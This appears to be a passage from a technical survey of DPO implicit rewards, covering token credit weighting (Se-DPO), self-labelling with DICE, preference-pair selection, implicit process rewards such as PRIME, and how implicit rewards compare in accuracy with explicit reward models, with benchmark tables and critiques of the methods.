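
The token rewards do not show when the true reward arrived. If choosing A gave a reward of 1 immediately and the endings then gave +1 or −1, every number in the table would stay the same. Preference labels compare whole responses, so they can't be used to distinguish these two schemes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the token-level reward as fixed only up to "potential-based shaping", the term for this freedom to move reward between tokens.

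Rafailov and colleagues illustrated credit assignment with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The token rewards of a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model changed mainly at the false details. This is promising, but one example does not show how often the credit is correct.

They also used beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial responses at each step. For an optimal DPO policy, this amounts to searching for responses with a high reward that are also likely under the reference model. Keeping five partial responses raised win rates by 10–15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered win rates, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

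#### Weighting tokens during training

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, use the token rewards to change DPO training itself. Standard DPO adds them up with equal weight, whereas Se-DPO multiplies each one by a credit cₜ:

L = −log σ(Σ cₜ r̂ₜ over the chosen response − Σ cₜ r̂ₜ over the rejected response)

A small network sets each token's credit from the size of the token's implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. The credits average 1 within each response. A credit of 2 corresponds to halving beta for that token. However, the normalising terms then no longer cancel exactly, so the loss only approximates a KL-penalised objective.

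Earlier work found that token rewards can give too much weight to punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to noise early in training and therefore keep updating the credits. In one run, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top 20% by credit early in training were still in the top 20% at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with preference labels from two different reward models. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates have no length adjustment.

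| Labels | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | DPO | 41.7% | 30.4% | 8.0 |
| PairRM | Fixed credits | 42.3% | 31.2% | 8.0 |
| PairRM | Se-DPO | 47.2% | 42.6% | 7.4 |
| ArmoRM | DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| ArmoRM | Fixed credits | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| ArmoRM | Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Updating the credits clearly helped on two benchmarks, but both Se-DPO models scored below the starting model's 7.9 on MT-Bench. The method may therefore have made the models worse at something the other two benchmarks do not measure.

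### Labelling new preference pairs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use a DPO model to label its own responses for further training. Their method, DICE, repeats these steps:

1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each response by its implicit reward minus a penalty for length, α times the number of characters.
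3. Label the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
4. Mix these pairs with some of the original preference data, to limit the damage from wrong labels.
5. Run DPO on the mixture, with the current policy as both the starting point and the new reference model.

The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Both starting models had already been through DPO on UltraFeedback.

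| Method | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| More DPO on the original data, two rounds | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Model prompted to judge its own responses, two rounds | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| DICE, one round | 19.0% | 25.1% |
| DICE, two rounds | 20.7% | 27.6% |

The length penalty was essential. Without it, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues searched for the α that brought this difference closest to zero, which was 0.023 for Zephyr. When they trained Zephyr for one round on generated pairs alone, the win rate was 18.9% with this penalty and 13.3% without it, the latter barely above the starting model's win rate. Doubling the penalty reduced the win rate to 14.4%. The right α depends on beta, because beta scales the implicit reward but not the penalty.

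Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds. They chose a beta of 0.01 or 0.1 based on AlpacaEval 2 performance, so the reported scores may be somewhat optimistic, although they tuned the competing methods the same way.

### Selecting training pairs

The implicit reward can also help choose which existing pairs to train on. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, scored four datasets with a DPO version of Llama 3 8B and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward margins. Scoring takes four forward passes per pair. They then trained a different model, the Tülu 3 8B SFT model, on these pairs. The table gives the trained model's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

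| Dataset | Smallest margins, 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92% | 16.58% | 17.84% |
| Skywork | 20.56% | 19.60% | 18.13% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41% | 17.53% | 18.44% |
| RLHFlow | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.74% |

Selection beat a random subset by 0.9 to 1.3 points on every dataset. On Skywork, the random subset also did better than the full dataset, so part of selection's gain over the full dataset came from training on less data.

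Results were weaker when Qi and colleagues used the selected pairs to train explicit reward models. They write that the selected pairs outperformed the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but their table shows this for only 11 of 20 scores. On three of the four datasets, overall accuracy was lower with the selected pairs than with the full dataset.

The theoretical argument for the method is also incomplete. Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with small margins have larger gradients, but they compute the margins with the scoring model. For the model about to start DPO, every margin is 0 and every pair has the same logistic weight. The method also counts negative margins as the smallest, so if the scoring model agreed with 75% of the labels, the selected 10% would all be pairs on which it disagreed. Some would be informative hard cases and others labelling errors.

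Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, try to separate these cases with an explicit reward model. They prefer pairs with a large explicit margin and an implicit margin close to zero:

selection score = |explicit reward margin| − |implicit reward margin|

In one example, the explicit model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2, while the implicit reward favoured the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margins would give 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, so the method gives the mislabelled pair low priority. Beta affects the ranking because only the explicit margin matters as beta approaches zero, and only the implicit margin matters when beta is very high.

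Other studies support the opposite approach. *Less is More* (2025) gives low priority to any pair with a small margin under either kind of reward. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that very difficult examples, identified by high validation loss, reduced win rates by 9.4% across four models trained on UltraFeedback. These studies define difficulty differently, so their results do not directly contradict one another, but they give no general rule. Any selection method should at least beat a random subset of the same size.

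### Rewarding the steps of a solution

Reinforcement learning on mathematics often rewards only the final answer, which doesn't show where a solution went wrong. Labelling every step is expensive. According to *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), implicit rewards are attractive here mainly because they provide step-level signals after training on labels for whole solutions.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) tested this idea on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. It compared DPO with several other losses, including cross-entropy, which needs only a right-or-wrong label for each solution, not pairs. Cross-entropy worked best when the scores served as weights in a vote among sampled solutions. Adding step-level labels brought no further improvement. Skill at scoring did not carry over to solving problems, since only the weakest scorer improved as a policy.

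*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRIME, a method that uses implicit rewards during reinforcement learning. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers. A separate language model, trained on these results as the policy changes, supplies an implicit reward for each token. The policy update combines the token rewards with the final result and compares each solution with the others for the same problem, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes.

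Cui and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and report an average improvement of 15.1% over the SFT model on reasoning benchmarks. The model card for the resulting model, *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, gives an average score of 48.9, a gain of 16.7 points. It lists 230,000 SFT examples and no separate data for training a reward model. For Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, it lists 2.5 million SFT examples, 618,000 reward-model examples and a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The gain over SFT does not isolate the effect of the token rewards, because it also includes the effect of rewarding correct answers.

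PRIME needs outcomes that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) removes this restriction for agents that act over many steps. It uses a DPO loss to train the reward model on pairs of complete attempts, with the previous policy as the reference.

### Accuracy compared with explicit reward models

Rafailov and colleagues left open in the original DPO paper how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* by training implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference data. They used three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and set beta to 0.03 for DPO.

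On new pairs from the training dataset, the implicit reward and explicit reward models were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case. It also did worse when only the prompts or only the source of the responses changed.

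This difference affected later training. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B, using each kind of reward to label new responses. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward's labels.

DICE, by Chen and colleagues, provides evidence in the other direction. It compared reward models on 500 pairs of responses sampled from Zephyr, with GPT-4o as the judge. Zephyr's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 62.4% for an explicit model trained on the same preferences and 65.6% for one trained on about nine times as many. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The results may conflict because DICE used responses to prompts from Zephyr's own training data, while Lin and colleagues labelled responses to a different set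 of prompts.

### Sensitivity to wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit rewards depend too heavily on the specific tokens in a response. An explicit reward model calculates its score from an internal vector representing the prompt and response together. Two responses with the same meaning tend to have similar vectors, so learning to favour one usually raises the score of the other.

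An implicit reward instead depends on the probability of each specific token. Consider responses of one token, and suppose that training changes only the output layer, which stores a vector U for each token. If h is the model's internal vector for the prompt, then for any tokens a and b:

log π(a | x) − log π(b | x) = (U_a − U_b) · h

Training the model to prefer "Yes" to "No" changes only the vectors for those two tokens. The difference in log-probability between "Sure" and "Never" stays the same as in the reference model, so their implicit rewards are equal. Razin and colleagues prove that, in this simplified setting, an implicit reward model has exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens absent from the training responses. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if its internal vectors capture the tokens' meaning.

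With longer responses, the ranking can reverse, because raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another with the same meaning. To test this, the researchers trained small models to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing, using four fixed wordings of each. Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate.

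Razin and colleagues then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on more realistic data. They used UltraFeedback for one set of runs and RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions, for another.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
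| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse when the wording changed but the task stayed similar, as the theory predicts. It did better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, so sensitivity to wording cannot be the only difference between the two kinds of reward. The 10.6-point gap on held-out UltraFeedback pairs is much larger than Lin and colleagues' results suggest, perhaps because the models and training settings differed.

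Another proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, but Razin and colleagues showed that it can learn to recognise them without learning to write them. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit model identified valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, yet it never generated a valid one.

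More recent evidence also favours explicit models, though the comparison is less controlled. On RMGAP, which tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit model. The two models had different training data, and RMGAP sums Tülu's log-ratios even though Tülu was trained with the length-normalised loss. Averaging the log-ratios per token might have given a different result.

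### When to trust the score

The case for using the implicit reward is strongest for ranking the policy's own responses to prompts similar to its training prompts, and weakest for using it as a general-purpose judge of other models' writing. Results on mathematics and code are mixed. The implicit reward beat the explicit reward on them after training on chat, but did little better than chance on unfamiliar mathematics data after training on RewardMATH.

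A developer can check whether the implicit reward suits a particular use by labelling several hundred pairs from the data it will score and measuring its accuracy on them. This is more informative than its accuracy on the original preference dataset. Paraphrasing both responses in each pair and scoring them again shows how often the ranking depends on wording. Comparing the lengths of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses can reveal the length bias that DICE corrects.

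If an explicit reward model is available, it should be tested the same way. An explicit model of similar size that is as accurate as the implicit reward is usually the better choice, because it needs one forward pass per response instead of two.
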